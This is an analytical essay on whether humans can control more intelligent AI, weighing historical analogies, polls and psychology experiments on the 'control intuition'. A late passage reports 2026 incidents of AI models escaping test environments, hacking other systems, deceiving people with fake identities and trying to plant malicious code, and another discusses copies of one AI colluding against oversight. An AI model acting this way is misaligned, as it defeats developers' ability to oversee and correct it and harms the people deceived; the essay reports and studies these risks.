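Bowkis (2025) argues in *Does AI pose an existential risk by default?* that Hinton's claim is wrong because people already control superhuman entities. A state or a large corporation combines the skills and knowledge of thousands of people and can do things no individual could. It can also do enormous damage, for example by starting a war. Yet people have so far guided states and companies, though imperfectly, mostly to their own benefit.

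Bowkis then heavily qualifies this claim, arguing that people have controlled these bodies only when a few individuals got a similarly powerful body to reward or punish them. For example, states impose sanctions on other states, and the European Union passes laws against misinformation on social media. Even this does not always work. Bowkis concludes that developers might do well to set powerful AI systems against one another. But control that depends on rivalry between powerful parties is at risk whenever those parties see more to gain from cooperating.

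States and companies also depend on the people who make them up, a weakness that Bowkis doesn't discuss. Clerks can leak documents, workers can strike, and soldiers can refuse to shoot. On 9 November 1989 a crowd gathered at a border crossing in East Berlin, and the officers on duty, who had no clear orders, opened the gate. The East German state was far more powerful than anyone in that crowd, but it could act only through people like those officers. A state that ran on AI systems would not need the cooperation of people like them.

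Grace makes a similar comparison by replacing "AI system" with "corporation" in the standard argument for AI risk. Corporations pursue goals that differ from what is good for people, and they are far more capable than any individual. By the same reasoning, they should take control of the future and ruin it, but few people believe this. Grace accepts that corporations might be safer because they consist of humans, or because they aren't clever or coherent enough. If so, she argues, anyone making the argument about AI has to include these differences and show that they apply to AI.

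The East India Company came closer than most to escaping control. London merchants founded it in 1600 to trade in spices. From 1765 it collected the taxes of Bengal, including during a famine in 1770 that killed a large part of the population. By the early nineteenth century it had an army of about 260,000 men, roughly twice the size of Britain's. Although the people of Bengal had no control over the company, Parliament did. It used that control slowly, beginning to regulate the company seriously in 1773 and taking over its territories only in 1858.

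AI Impacts finds some reassurance in colonial history, because more powerful countries have arguably controlled weaker ones without wiping them out, and most colonised countries eventually became independent. This is a fair reason to doubt that a capability gap must lead to extinction, but it is less reassuring about harm short of extinction, as Bengal shows. Colonised people were also as intelligent as their rulers, so they could learn the rulers' methods of war, law and administration and use them to resist. People facing much more capable machines might not be able to catch up in this way.

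Armies are a simpler test, because the army of almost any country could quickly overpower its government, yet in many countries it never tries. When President Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur in 1951, MacArthur was a popular hero commanding the war in Korea, but he gave up his command and returned home. Most American soldiers believed that the president had the right to dismiss him. An officer who disagreed would still have needed thousands of others to join him in resisting, and he could not have found out whether they would without risking arrest. Where such beliefs are weaker, armies do take power, as in Chile in 1973 and Myanmar in 2021.

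The Mamluks of Egypt are the most famous case of armed servants replacing their masters. Rulers bought them as boys, mostly from Turkic peoples north of the Black Sea, converted them to Islam and trained them as elite cavalry. Sultan al-Salih Ayyub bought a great many because he did not trust his other troops. They served him loyally until he died in November 1249, while Louis IX of France was leading a crusade into Egypt. They then helped to defeat the crusaders and capture Louis. The new sultan, al-Salih's son Turanshah, began giving the best offices to his own followers and threatening his father's Mamluk officers, who killed him in May 1250. One of them soon became sultan, and Mamluks ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

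Unlike Wiener's Greek slaves, the Mamluks are a documented case, although they took over by force rather than by greater intelligence. Al-Salih could never outfight them, but he was safe because they owed their careers to him. That protection ended when their interests conflicted with the new sultan's. By then the dynasty needed them to win a war and had no other force strong enough to restrain them.

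### Leaders with cleverer subordinates

In all these institutional cases the stronger party is ahead in force or organisation. Hinton's claim is about intelligence, and the workplace is the obvious place to find less intelligent people controlling more intelligent ones. General Leslie Groves, an army engineer, ran the American project that built the first atomic bombs and had authority over some of the best physicists alive. In July 1945 seventy of the project's scientists signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless Japan had first refused public terms of surrender. The petition never reached him, and the bombing went ahead.

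Groves could overrule physicists who disagreed with him openly, but he did not stop Klaus Fuchs, who was passing the bomb's design to the Soviet Union and confessed only in 1950. Economists use principal-agent models to study problems like this, where one person relies on another who knows more. Fuchs is a more worrying precedent for AI than the physicists who disagreed openly, because he looked to Groves just like a loyal employee.

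Statistics on company bosses suggest that it is normal for people to manage others who are smarter than they are. *Are CEOs born leaders?*, by Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, uses the tests that the Swedish military gave to nearly all men at age 18. Its data cover 1.3 million men, 26,000 of whom later ran a company. The median chief executive of a large company (one with assets of at least $1.3 billion) was in the top 17 percent for cognitive ability. If a company's male staff matched the general population, about 170 in every 1,000 would have scored higher than such a boss. Fewer than a fifth of these chief executives were in the top 5 percent.

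The military also had psychologists interview each man and rate qualities such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. This rating predicted who would become a chief executive better than the cognitive tests did. When Adams and colleagues combined both measures with height, the median large-company chief executive rose to the top 5 percent. Even so, more than 100 times as many men in managerial jobs had a better combination of the three traits but did not run a large company during the study's seven years.

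Intelligence helps people get power. Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, found that Swedish municipal politicians are smarter on average than the people they represent. But the advantage is modest. Grace cites an estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people with the average IQ of 100. She adds that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world.

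A large advantage in intelligence may even reduce a leader's influence. Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017), in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, studied 379 middle managers, mostly from seven multinational companies, and had IQ scores for 171 of them. Subordinates, colleagues and bosses rated how well each one led. The ratings rose with IQ up to about 120 and were declining by an IQ of 128. Simonton's 1985 theory had predicted such a peak, on the grounds that a leader should be clever enough to withstand criticism from rivals but not so clever that the group can't follow. For these managers, the theory predicted a peak at about 124, some 18 points above the people they led. The difference between that and the observed peak of 120 was small enough to be chance.

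The study measured what people thought of their managers, which can differ from how much the managers achieved. Antonakis and colleagues mention research on American presidents in which the most brilliant performed better in office but won their elections by the narrowest margins. They also quote a cynical remark from 1969 that "the crowd prefers to be ill-governed by people it can understand".

This gives little reassurance about AI. The theory assumes that very clever leaders do not simplify what they say because it would make them seem condescending or unsophisticated, but a machine could explain itself differently to every listener. The intelligence gaps in these studies are also small. A manager with an IQ of 106 can usually understand what an employee with an IQ of 128 has done once the employee explains it, and can ask another clever employee to check. These results are good evidence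 against the claim Hinton made on CNN, but they provide little evidence against the version about "much less intelligent things".

Grace answers the objection that ability gaps between people are small. In chess, the best human players are about 2,000 rating points above the worst, and computers took from the 1950s until 1997 to get from amateur level to beating the world champion. So human ability covers a wide range, at least in chess, and cleverer people still have not taken over. But the best chess players have no special reason or means to rule the worst ones, so her example doesn't show what would happen between parties that far apart in planning, persuasion and strategy.

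### Head starts and resources

Some people answer the worry about AI by saying that a gorilla would easily beat Einstein in a cage. Intelligence needs time and materials to be useful, and in a short fight the physically stronger side wins. People are now the stronger side because they control nearly all the power stations, factories, armies and money. They can also do without computers far better than AI can.

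The obvious reply is that the gorilla's advantage comes mostly from the cage. Outside it, Einstein could stay away from the gorilla or come back with a rifle. But the critics have a better example in the Neanderthals, who died out after modern humans spread into their territory. If the Neanderthals had already held the whole planet, had been able to kill every modern human easily, and had known that these newcomers would one day replace them, modern humans' intelligence might have helped them very little.

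Grace argues more generally that money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty also bring power, and she knows of no reason why an advantage in intelligence should eventually outweigh all of these. An AI system that can't own property, vote or collect wages would start at a severe disadvantage, and people can decide whether to remove it.

The value of a head start depends on the size of the gap in ability. With an extra queen, an ordinary chess player will beat someone a little better, but a complete beginner will probably still lose to a grandmaster. Nobody knows what would be equivalent to a queen in a conflict between people and machines. A head start also protects people only if they use it in time. The imaginary Neanderthals know what is coming and have no reason to keep the newcomers alive, whereas people disagree about whether AI threatens them and have strong reasons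 to give it money, computers and access to their affairs, because these make it more useful.

### AI in late 2026

As of late 2026, AI systems outperform people at research mathematics and some other tasks, but people still own the computers, choose the tasks and can end a run. This is the closest thing to a direct test of the control intuition, and the result can be read in two ways.

Machines have surpassed experts at mathematics, about as pure an example of hard thinking as there is, without slipping out of human control. On one reading, this counts against the intuition. Agar made a similar observation about Watson, the IBM computer that beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Afterward, the human players left and made plans for the rest of the day, and someone switched Watson off. Agar thought Watson was harmless because it knew a great deal but could do very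 little. It could name New Zealand's second-largest city but could not plan a trip there. He expected machines to become better at acting in the world only gradually. Today's systems plan and act far more than Watson did, and people still direct them, so his explanation does not cover every machine that people have kept under control.

On the other reading, the test has not yet taken place. A system that is better than people at mathematics and some other things is not yet smarter than them in general, and a system that people can switch off is not out of their control. If such a system does no harm, that is no reason to think that one that was smarter than people and out of their control would be safe.

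Both readings are partly right. Present AI is evidence against a crude form of the control premise, in which superior skill at any difficult task is enough to end human control. It is not evidence about what an uncontrolled system would do. But people who take the second reading should say in advance which abilities would count as general superiority. If they can dismiss each new ability after it appears, no amount of successful control could count against their view.

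Human control of AI has also failed at times. Egan (2026) reports in *Godfather of AI* that in July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked into other systems. Meta disclosed a similar case in August. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, revealed that an Anthropic model had used fake identities to deceive real people, without anyone prompting it to, and had tried to plant malicious code. Hinton called the incidents "somewhat scary" and expects more of them as the systems get smarter. He also said that "we're still in control", which he sees as the reason people may still have time to make AI benevolent.

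Ben Goertzel, a computer scientist who helped to popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", told Egan that the models were amoral rather than evil and were only trying to complete their goals. If so, a model can break out of its limits without being designed to rebel. The incidents were failures of control, since the models did things their developers had tried to prevent, but they were limited, and the companies found out about them and made them public. They are more consistent with the view that control gets harder as models become more capable than with the view that control is easy, but they don't show whether developers will keep up.

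### What made control possible

The weaker party rarely stayed in control by being clever. Where the gap was widest, between the mother and her baby, shared motives protected the weaker side. Shared motives also explain much of why armies obey, and why the Mamluks obeyed al-Salih but killed his son. Hinton does not think AI shares our motives yet. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as saying in September 2026 that the machines' "main concern is not our well-being" at present, but achieving whatever goal people give them. That leaves people exposed to Russell's King Midas problem.

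Rivals of equal strength saved Henry VI from his uncle, and Bowkis's account of states relies mostly on such rivals. People could have AI systems from different companies check one another in the same way. This might work less well than it does with lords or generals, who find it hard to trust each other. Hinton told The Spectator that digital systems can share what they learn instantly, across thousands of copies. A conspiracy among copies of one system would not face the problem that kept American officers from joining a coup. Systems with different goals might still have reasons to report one another.

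The party that starts in charge has an advantage because it makes the rules. Al-Salih chose which boys to buy and how to train them. Groves decided what each physicist was allowed to know. AI developers have an even stronger position, since they can inspect, copy, retrain and delete their systems, which no ruler could do to a soldier. But the Mamluk case is a warning that this advantage shrinks as the stronger party becomes indispensable.

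A weaker party can control a stronger one more easily when the gap in ability is small, because it can then check the stronger party's work. This is how a chief executive can run a company full of cleverer people, but people would not be able to check the work of a much more capable AI.

### Which cases to count

Counting which side prevailed in past cases is difficult to interpret because of the reference class problem. A reference class is the set of past cases with which someone compares a new one, and different sets can give different answers. For example, an insurer estimating how long a female mountaineer will live gets one answer from other women her age and another from other mountaineers, and the mountaineer belongs to both groups.

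| Weaker and stronger party | The stronger party's advantage | Does the weaker party have control? | How it ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gorillas and humans | Planning, tools, cooperation | No, and it never did | Gorillas live where people let them |
| Beetles and elephants | Learning and memory | No, but neither do the elephants | Both live on |
| A baby and its mother | Almost everything | Very little | The child grows up |
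| Natural selection and humans | Foresight | It did for most of human history | People invented contraception |
| The people of Bengal and the East India Company | Force, money, organisation | No | The British state replaced the company in 1858 |
| Citizens and their state | Force and organisation | In some countries | Still going on |
| A civilian government and its army | Force | In many countries | Still going on, with coups in some places |
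| Egypt's sultans and the Mamluks | Fighting | Until 1250 | The Mamluks ruled until 1517 |
| Executives and cleverer staff | Reasoning or technical skill | Usually | Still going on |
| AI companies and their systems in 2026 | Research mathematics and some other tasks | Mostly | Still going on |

In six of these ten cases the weaker party has had control for a long time, at least in some places. If what matters about AI is that it will be better than people at nearly everything, the only relevant cases are the gorillas, the baby and perhaps natural selection, and none of those three weaker parties has much control today. If it matters more that people build AI for their own purposes, the relevant cases are those in which the weaker side set up, hired or bought the stronger one, which are states, armies, Mamluks, staff and present AI. The weaker side has had control in all five, although in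 Egypt it lost control of the Mamluks completely. If each pair counts separately, the millions of managers with a cleverer employee outnumber all the other cases, and control looks almost certain.

Either comparison is reasonable, because the institutional cases resemble AI in how the relationship begins and the animal cases in how wide the gap in ability may become. Neither group has the combination that makes AI unusual, in which the weaker party designs the stronger one, starts with all the power, and may end up far behind it in every important skill.

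Another problem with Hinton's phrase "very few examples" is that it omits how many chances there have been. Humans have never met anything more capable than themselves across the board, so they have had no opportunity to try to control it. Similarly, very few patients in a village that has never had a doctor have been cured by one, but that isn't evidence about how well doctors treat patients. Some forecasters use the extinctions of other species as evidence instead, but those species were not trying to control anyone.

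The cases of successful control are also a biased sample, because people tend to avoid hiring, arming or buying those they don't expect to control. A prison governor, for example, lets a dangerous prisoner do the accounts only after judging it safe. So the success rate among employees and soldiers partly reflects how carefully employers and rulers chose them. That rate would carry over to AI only if companies were equally careful and held back any system they doubted they could control, even when a competitor was about to release its own.

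## Who shares the intuition and what produces it

Past cases don't settle whether the control intuition is right, and polls don't clearly show how many people share it. Pollsters have asked Americans many questions about the dangers of AI, but rarely about the intuition itself, which is conditional. Someone who doubts that anyone will build a machine both smarter than people and out of their control could accept the intuition and never worry about AI. People can also worry about AI for other reasons, such as expecting it to take their jobs.

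### What pollsters have found

On 30 September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* reported that 38 percent of American adults were very concerned, and another 35 percent somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Although the poll followed public warnings about rogue AI agents, 52 percent worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent worried more about autonomous AI agents. The control intuition is about the agents, so it probably isn't the main reason for most people's concern.

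Quinnipiac University Poll's earlier *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), conducted from 19 to 23 March, asked 1,397 adults how concerned they were about AI, without naming any danger. Eighty percent were concerned, and the share who were very concerned was again 38 percent. The match may be a coincidence, but we would also expect it if many people have a general level of unease about AI and report it whatever the question.

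Poll results depend heavily on how the question is worded. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27 percent of registered voters thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things, but is 'kill all humans'* cites a Yahoo/YouGov poll (2025) in which 53 percent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of respondents warned of a moderate risk.

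| Source | Date | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September 2026 | US adults | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| The Express Tribune | September 2026 | Americans | The risk that AI could destroy humanity | About two-thirds see a moderate risk |
| Jain | 29 May to 3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether AI is likely to cause human extinction | 27% say it is likely |
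| Yahoo/YouGov | 23 to 27 October 2025 | 1,770 US adults | How likely it is that AI will destroy humanity | 53% say very or somewhat likely |

Part of the spread comes from the word "concerned", which can describe how likely people think a disaster is or how bad it would be. A father may be very concerned while his daughter is on a plane, even though he knows it will almost certainly land safely.

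The question closest to the control intuition comes from a survey published by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works to reduce extreme risks from technology. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports the responses of 2,000 American adults surveyed between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI", meaning systems far better than the best humans at almost all mental tasks, then rated possible reasons for not developing it. Sixty-six percent called the risk of AI "becoming impossible to control" a good reason, and 23 percent called it a bad one.

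About two-thirds of Americans accept something like the intuition when someone spells out what "smarter" means. But they had already been told in the description that superhuman AI could outmanoeuvre human organisations, and that critics warned of extreme risks while supporters promised enormous benefits. All six listed risks also scored between 61 and 66 percent, although they ranged from human extinction to a transformation of society and its values. If people had a distinct worry about control, it should have stood out more.

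The survey also tested what people knew about the abilities of current AI. Among those with high scores, 77 percent called loss of control a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 52 percent of those with low scores. This is weaker evidence than it appears that learning about AI strengthens the intuition, because the test partly measured worry about control. Respondents scored better if they knew, among other things, that AI could already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, and anyone who believes that has a reason to worry. By contrast, 52 percent of people who worked in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development.

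The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) emphasises another result: 64 percent of respondents want superhuman AI to be developed either never or only after scientists have shown it to be safe and controllable. Many of them may believe control is possible and want proof of it first.

### Answers that do not fit together

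In the Yahoo/YouGov survey, 63 percent thought it likely that AI's intellect will one day outgrow human control, but 61 percent thought it likely that AI "will never surpass human intelligence". Those figures total 124 percent, so at least 24 percent of the sample called both statements likely.

Respondents probably judged each statement separately and found that both sounded plausible. They also had little reason to think hard. They had already answered at least 50 other questions, on subjects that included grocery prices, a new White House ballroom and whether they could fall for a chatbot, and 42 percent of them had never used a chatbot. A careful person could still defend that pair of answers. Millions of AI systems no smarter than people might escape human control, and "somewhat likely" may mean a 40 percent chance to some respondents, who could then use it for two outcomes that can't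 both happen.

Poll answers of this kind are therefore poor evidence of considered judgement, and it would be a mistake to cite the 63 percent as if they had weighed the arguments. The answers may still be reasonable evidence that people have the intuition, since an intuition is a quick reaction to an idea.

Many people may not picture AI as smarter than themselves. In a poll from 29 May to 1 June 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 43 percent of Americans thought AI reasoned worse than humans and 21 percent thought it reasoned about as well.

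### How high the worry ranks

Superintelligent AI is seldom people's first concern. When Pew Research Center asked people who rated the risks of AI as high to explain why in their own words, they most often said that AI would weaken human skills and connections. An open question like this is a better test of what people think of unprompted than a list that already contains the phrase "impossible to control". YouGov found that 41 percent of Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race, about half the share who were concerned about its effect on misinformation (84 percent) or privacy (83 percent). In 2023, YouGov also found that at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people than AI did.

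In Jain's poll, only 6 percent of voters put AI among their two most important issues, and 25 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but still left it out of their top two. Some of this second group may have felt that no politician could do anything about it. Others probably didn't believe their answer in the way they believe in everyday problems such as high rent.

### Whether "smarter" alone sounds dangerous

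Experiments can test which facts about a machine produce the intuition, because a researcher can change one fact and keep the rest the same. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, changed how intelligent the machine was. They ran nine studies with 3,895 people, mainly in Britain, and registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards. In the five main studies, participants read about either an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom.

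People expected a more intelligent AI to be more moral. To find out what they meant by this, Myers and Everett separated moral competence, which is understanding what is right and wrong, from moral motivation, which is wanting to help others, avoid harm and be fair. An intelligent psychopath, for example, may know exactly what other people consider wrong and not care. Participants expected OmegaAI to improve in both respects, even when the researchers defined intelligence only as skill at achieving goals. In one study, when a breakthrough turned a very unintelligent OmegaAI into a superhuman one, ratings of its moral motivation rose by 1.07 standard deviations, about twice the rise for Tom after he took a pill with the same effect. Most of these people evidently don't share the view behind the orthogonality thesis, that we can infer little about an agent's goals from its intelligence.

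The results for danger were much less consistent. In Pilot A, participants who had read optimistic forecasts of AI's future intelligence expected AI to be more moral and trustworthy, but also more dangerous.

| Study | What participants read | Danger from a smarter AI | Danger from a smarter human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot A | Experts who were optimistic or pessimistic about how intelligent AI will become | Higher | Not tested |
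| Pilot B | An AI with high or low intelligence, shown by its work on vaccines | Lower | Not tested |
| Pilot C | A language model that suddenly became more intelligent | Higher | Not tested |
| Pilot D | An autonomous agent that suddenly became more intelligent | Higher | Not tested |
| Study 1a | OmegaAI or Tom, with very high or very low intelligence | No difference | Lower |
| Study 1b | OmegaAI or Tom, before and after a leap in intelligence | No reduction | Higher |
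| Study 2a | As in 1a, with intelligence defined as skill at achieving goals | No difference | No difference |
| Study 2b | As in 1b, with the same definition as 2a | Slightly lower | Higher |
| Study 3 | OmegaAI or Tom, with direct questions about how the leap would change each trait | Higher | Higher |

Participants saw a smarter AI as more dangerous in four of the nine studies and less dangerous in two. Neither decrease is very convincing. The AI in Pilot B had made a breakthrough in vaccine research, so participants may have been responding to the vaccines. In Study 2b the drop was so small that the data were about equally consistent with no change. The other three studies showed no clear effect of intelligence.

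Myers and Everett suggest that people expect a smarter AI to be more able to do harm but less willing to, and that these expectations have opposite effects on how dangerous it seems. Study 3 supports this explanation, because participants who expected a larger rise in moral motivation tended to expect less danger when the researchers accounted for moral competence. But the studies did not compare an AI that people could control with one they couldn't, so they test only the "smarter" half of the intuition.

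### Machines that act on their own

In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 2,702 American adults. Participants read about Corion, a fictional office assistant that did sums and summarised information. Some read that Corion was autonomous, meaning that it could turn itself on, choose its own goals and act independently of others. Others read that it was sentient, meaning that it could sense and feel. All participants then said how harmful they thought AI in general might be, for example to future generations.

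Describing Corion as autonomous raised perceived harm in all three experiments that varied autonomy. Describing it as sentient raised perceived harm by about as much in Experiment 2, which did not say whether Corion was autonomous. When Experiments 3 and 4 specified both traits separately, sentience no longer affected perceived harm. Pauketat and colleagues think that people who read about a sentient AI may have assumed that it was autonomous too.

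The effect of autonomy was small. In Experiment 1 it was about half a point on a seven-point scale, and in Experiment 4, the largest, autonomy explained only about 0.3 percent of the variation in perceived harm. It also never increased support for banning advanced AI. Still, the autonomous Corion had done nothing alarming. It had turned itself on when a breeze cooled the room, stopped doing its sums and started reading about wind and heat. People do have less control over an assistant that switches itself on and drops its work, whatever it reads. The control intuition is a worry about this lack of control, so the result fits it even if, as a sceptic could say, people find menace in anything that acts by itself.

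Together, the two sets of experiments suggest that people have mixed feelings about greater intelligence alone, while autonomy makes them slightly more alarmed, and does so more consistently. Neither team varied intelligence and autonomy in the same experiment, which would be the most direct test of the intuition.

### A false alarm

Some critics use a debunking argument against the intuition. They argue that whatever causes people to have it would do so whether or not it was true. If a man believes his neighbour is a thief only because a fortune teller said so, he has no good reason for the belief, although the neighbour may be a thief.

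One such explanation is that people evolved to be jumpy. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse compares human defences to a smoke detector, which is set to go off too often because burnt toast does so much less harm than a house fire. If running from a rustle in the grass uses 1 unit of energy, and staying put when there is a predator is as bad as losing 100, an animal should run whenever the chance of a predator is above 1 in 100. Even if it follows this rule perfectly, up to 99 of every 100 rustles it runs from may be only the wind. If the control intuition comes from the same kind of alarm, people would feel it about many powerful strangers who meant them no harm.

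But smoke detectors also go off when there is a fire, so it would be foolish to remove them because burnt toast sets them off. An oversensitive alarm is still informative if it is more likely to sound when there is danger than when there isn't.

It's also doubtful that this alarm explains most people's worry about AI. Ancient defences respond to things like snakes, heights and angry faces, whereas people usually encounter AI as polite text on a screen. A quarter of Jain's voters thought that AI would probably end humanity but still ranked other issues above it, which would be strange if they felt this alarm. The explanation fits Russell's "queasy feeling" better than it fits the beliefs of researchers who have studied the problem for decades, although they too may have looked hardest for reasons that agreed with the feeling.

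### Science fiction

Another explanation is that people get the intuition from films and other fiction. Pauketat and colleagues note that the word "robot" comes from a play in which robots rebel against humanity, and that writers were casting intelligent machines as villains long before anyone could build one. The play is Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.*, published in 1920. A person who has grown up with such stories may find a machine revolt easy to imagine and so think it likely, whether or not real machines are dangerous.

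This is probably partly true. It explains why so many people picture a robot with a gun, although the arguments for concern require only a machine that is indifferent to people. But fiction is also full of likeable machines, such as R2-D2 in *Star Wars* and Data in *Star Trek*, and critics need to explain why the villains left a deeper impression. People may already have found the idea of an uncontrollable superior frightening, and writers may have used it for that reason. Butler was writing in 1872, before there were robot films to copy. If he and Čapek were drawing on the intuition, their stories may have spread it and made it more vivid, but they did not create it.

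Comparing people who know stories about dangerous AI with people who don't would help to settle whether films produce the intuition. Some countries, such as Japan, where *Astro Boy* has been popular since the 1950s, also have a tradition of friendlier stories about robots. If the intuition were much weaker there, even among people who thought AI would become just as powerful, the case that films produce it would be considerably stronger.

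### Human ambition in a machine

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human ambition onto machines. Natural selection made our ancestors both clever and eager for status, so we find it hard to imagine great intelligence without a will to dominate. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun similarly argued in *Scientific American* in 2019 that intelligence does not itself produce a drive for power, and that machines have no evolutionary history that would have given them one.

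If most people do this, a leap in intelligence should make an AI seem more threatening, much as it does a man. Myers and Everett mostly found otherwise. In Studies 1b and 2b, the leap made Tom seem more dangerous, but not OmegaAI. Participants also expected OmegaAI's moral motivation to improve more than Tom's. Ordinary British adults seem to project kindness onto clever machines at least as readily as ambition. But Pinker was mainly criticizing technologists, who may imagine AI differently.

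His argument has two other weaknesses. The main argument for expecting AI to seek power is instrumental convergence, which doesn't assume any love of power. Today's language models also learn from the writing of people who do compete for status, so they could pick up some of the same habits. Zador and LeCun wrote before such models became widespread. Attributing human motives to a machine is more reasonable, and perhaps sometimes correct, when the machine has learned by imitating humans.

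Pinker also says that goals are separate from intelligence, so a clever machine need not want to conquer anyone. His opponents share this premise, which equally implies that the machine need not care about anyone.

### Fear of outsiders

The economist Robin Hanson suspects that much of the fear of AI is the ordinary distrust people feel towards outsiders. He prefers to think of advanced AIs as humanity's descendants, which would inherit much of human culture and then change it, as every generation does. Pauketat and colleagues cite research showing that people do see AI systems as an outgroup, a group they don't belong to. Distrust of outgroups has a terrible record, and people have often felt it most strongly about neighbours who posed no threat.

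Prejudice against a group usually weakens when people get to know its members. Concern about AI doesn't seem to follow that pattern. Quinnipiac found that between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37 to 51 percent, while the share who expected it to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 to 55 percent. In the March poll, half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31 percent of those who said they knew hardly anything. The questions covered AI in general, including jobs, so they don't isolate the fear of losing control.

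Outsiders are also sometimes dangerous, as the East India Company was to the people of Bengal. Distrust of strangers is a bad guide when it responds to their accents or faces rather than to their abilities and aims. Hanson's explanation therefore most weakens the intuition in people who would trust an equally powerful and unaccountable human being. Many Americans don't seem inclined to trust such a person. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

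### Debunking the opposite intuitions

People who feel calm about AI also have intuitions, such as that a smarter machine will be a kinder one. Most of Myers and Everett's participants seem to believe this, possibly because they are generalising from people. Humans depend on one another, so a clever person usually has good reasons to keep promises and avoid making enemies. Another possible cause is the halo effect, in which one good quality makes people assume others, as when teachers think that a good-looking pupil must also be bright. Myers and Everett doubt that a simple halo effect explains everything, partly because participants expected intelligence to improve an AI's moral competence more than its moral motivation. Participants may also have assumed that developers would build a good machine. Any of these causes could make people expect kindness from a machine that had none.

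The belief that intelligence brings kindness could still be true. Myers and Everett cite research showing that, among current AI systems, more capable models tend to match human moral judgements more closely. They attribute this mostly to developers' work on making the models behave well. If so, people are roughly right about today's systems for the wrong reason, and they would misjudge a system whose developer skipped that work. The belief might even make skipping it more likely, since people who hold it have less reason to demand safety work.

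The calm side also has philosophical arguments. Socrates held that nobody does wrong knowingly, which would make a sufficiently wise machine good. Tracing that belief to a halo effect doesn't answer Socrates, just as tracing the control intuition to *The Terminator* doesn't answer Russell.

The other calming intuition is that the world will go on as usual. People have it because the world has continued every day of their lives, but that would be true whether or not a catastrophe was coming. The philosopher Bertrand Russell illustrated this with a chicken whose owner feeds it every day and finally wrings its neck. The chicken has the most evidence that the man is its friend on the day he kills it. Human extinction is an extreme case because nobody can remember an earlier one. Still, the expectation that tomorrow will be much like today has been right far more often than predictions of doom,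 so it deserves some trust, though less when something new has appeared.

Self-interest can lead people to believe that AI is dangerous or that it isn't. AI workers' careers depend on its progress, which may be one reason so many of them support unrestricted development. Organisations that warn about AI raise money by doing so.

Political loyalty may affect both sides too. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 percent of American liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023. The figure has since risen to 61 percent for liberals, while for conservatives it is 44 percent. Both groups saw the same advances in AI, so those advances can't fully explain the difference. Clearer Thinking, which asked about 16 separate worries, found no significant effect of politics on overall concern about AI, so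 the split may be specific to the question of human survival. Each side could attribute the other's view to feelings about the people who run AI companies, with liberals growing more afraid because they dislike them and conservatives staying calm because they like them.

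## Whether an intuition counts as evidence, and how much

Two people can agree about what causes the control intuition and still disagree about how much weight to give it. Philosophers have argued for decades over whether intuitions are evidence, mostly using examples from logic, ethics and the theory of knowledge. The control intuition differs from most of those examples because it is a prediction about what a machine would do, so its weight depends mostly on how often intuitions of that kind turn out to be right.

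### Four views of intuition

The philosopher Michael Huemer sets out the most generous view in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Conservatism*. He argues that if something seems true to a person who has no reason to doubt it, that person has at least some justification for believing it. A reason for doubt can be evidence that the belief is false, or evidence that the impression behind it is unreliable. A stick half under water looks bent, but running a hand along it gives evidence that it is straight. An object under a red lamp looks red and may really be red, but anyone who notices the lamp can no longer learn the colour by looking. Similarly, a proof that people could always control a smarter machine would be evidence against the control intuition. Learning that people feel the same alarm about harmless novelties would show only that the intuition is a poor guide, and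 the machine might still be dangerous.

Huemer's most controversial argument is that rejecting all seemings is self-defeating, because people base all their plausible beliefs on how things seem, including any belief that seemings are worthless. Critics object that his view justifies absurd beliefs. Suppose a man with a brain malfunction looks at a walnut tree, and it seems to him that someone planted it on 24 April 1914. Huemer accepts that the man would have some justification if he had no reason for doubt, but says that any normal person knows we can't date a tree by looking at it. He adds that a belief with very serious consequences may need much more justification before anyone acts on it. The control intuition can easily meet Huemer's standard for some justification, but that would tell us little about how to regulate AI.

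George Bealer's *Intuition and the Autonomy of Philosophy* (1998) makes a stronger claim for a smaller class of intuitions. He thinks intuitions that something must be so, such as that a statement and its denial can't both be true, are as basic a source of evidence as experience, and so need no other support. He excludes the intuition that a house will fall if someone undermines it, because we can easily conceive of the house staying up. We can just as easily conceive of an uncontrollable superhuman machine that leaves everyone in peace, so his argument gives the control intuition no special standing. On his account, a hunch counts as evidence only if the person's best overall theory of the world implies that such hunches are reliable.

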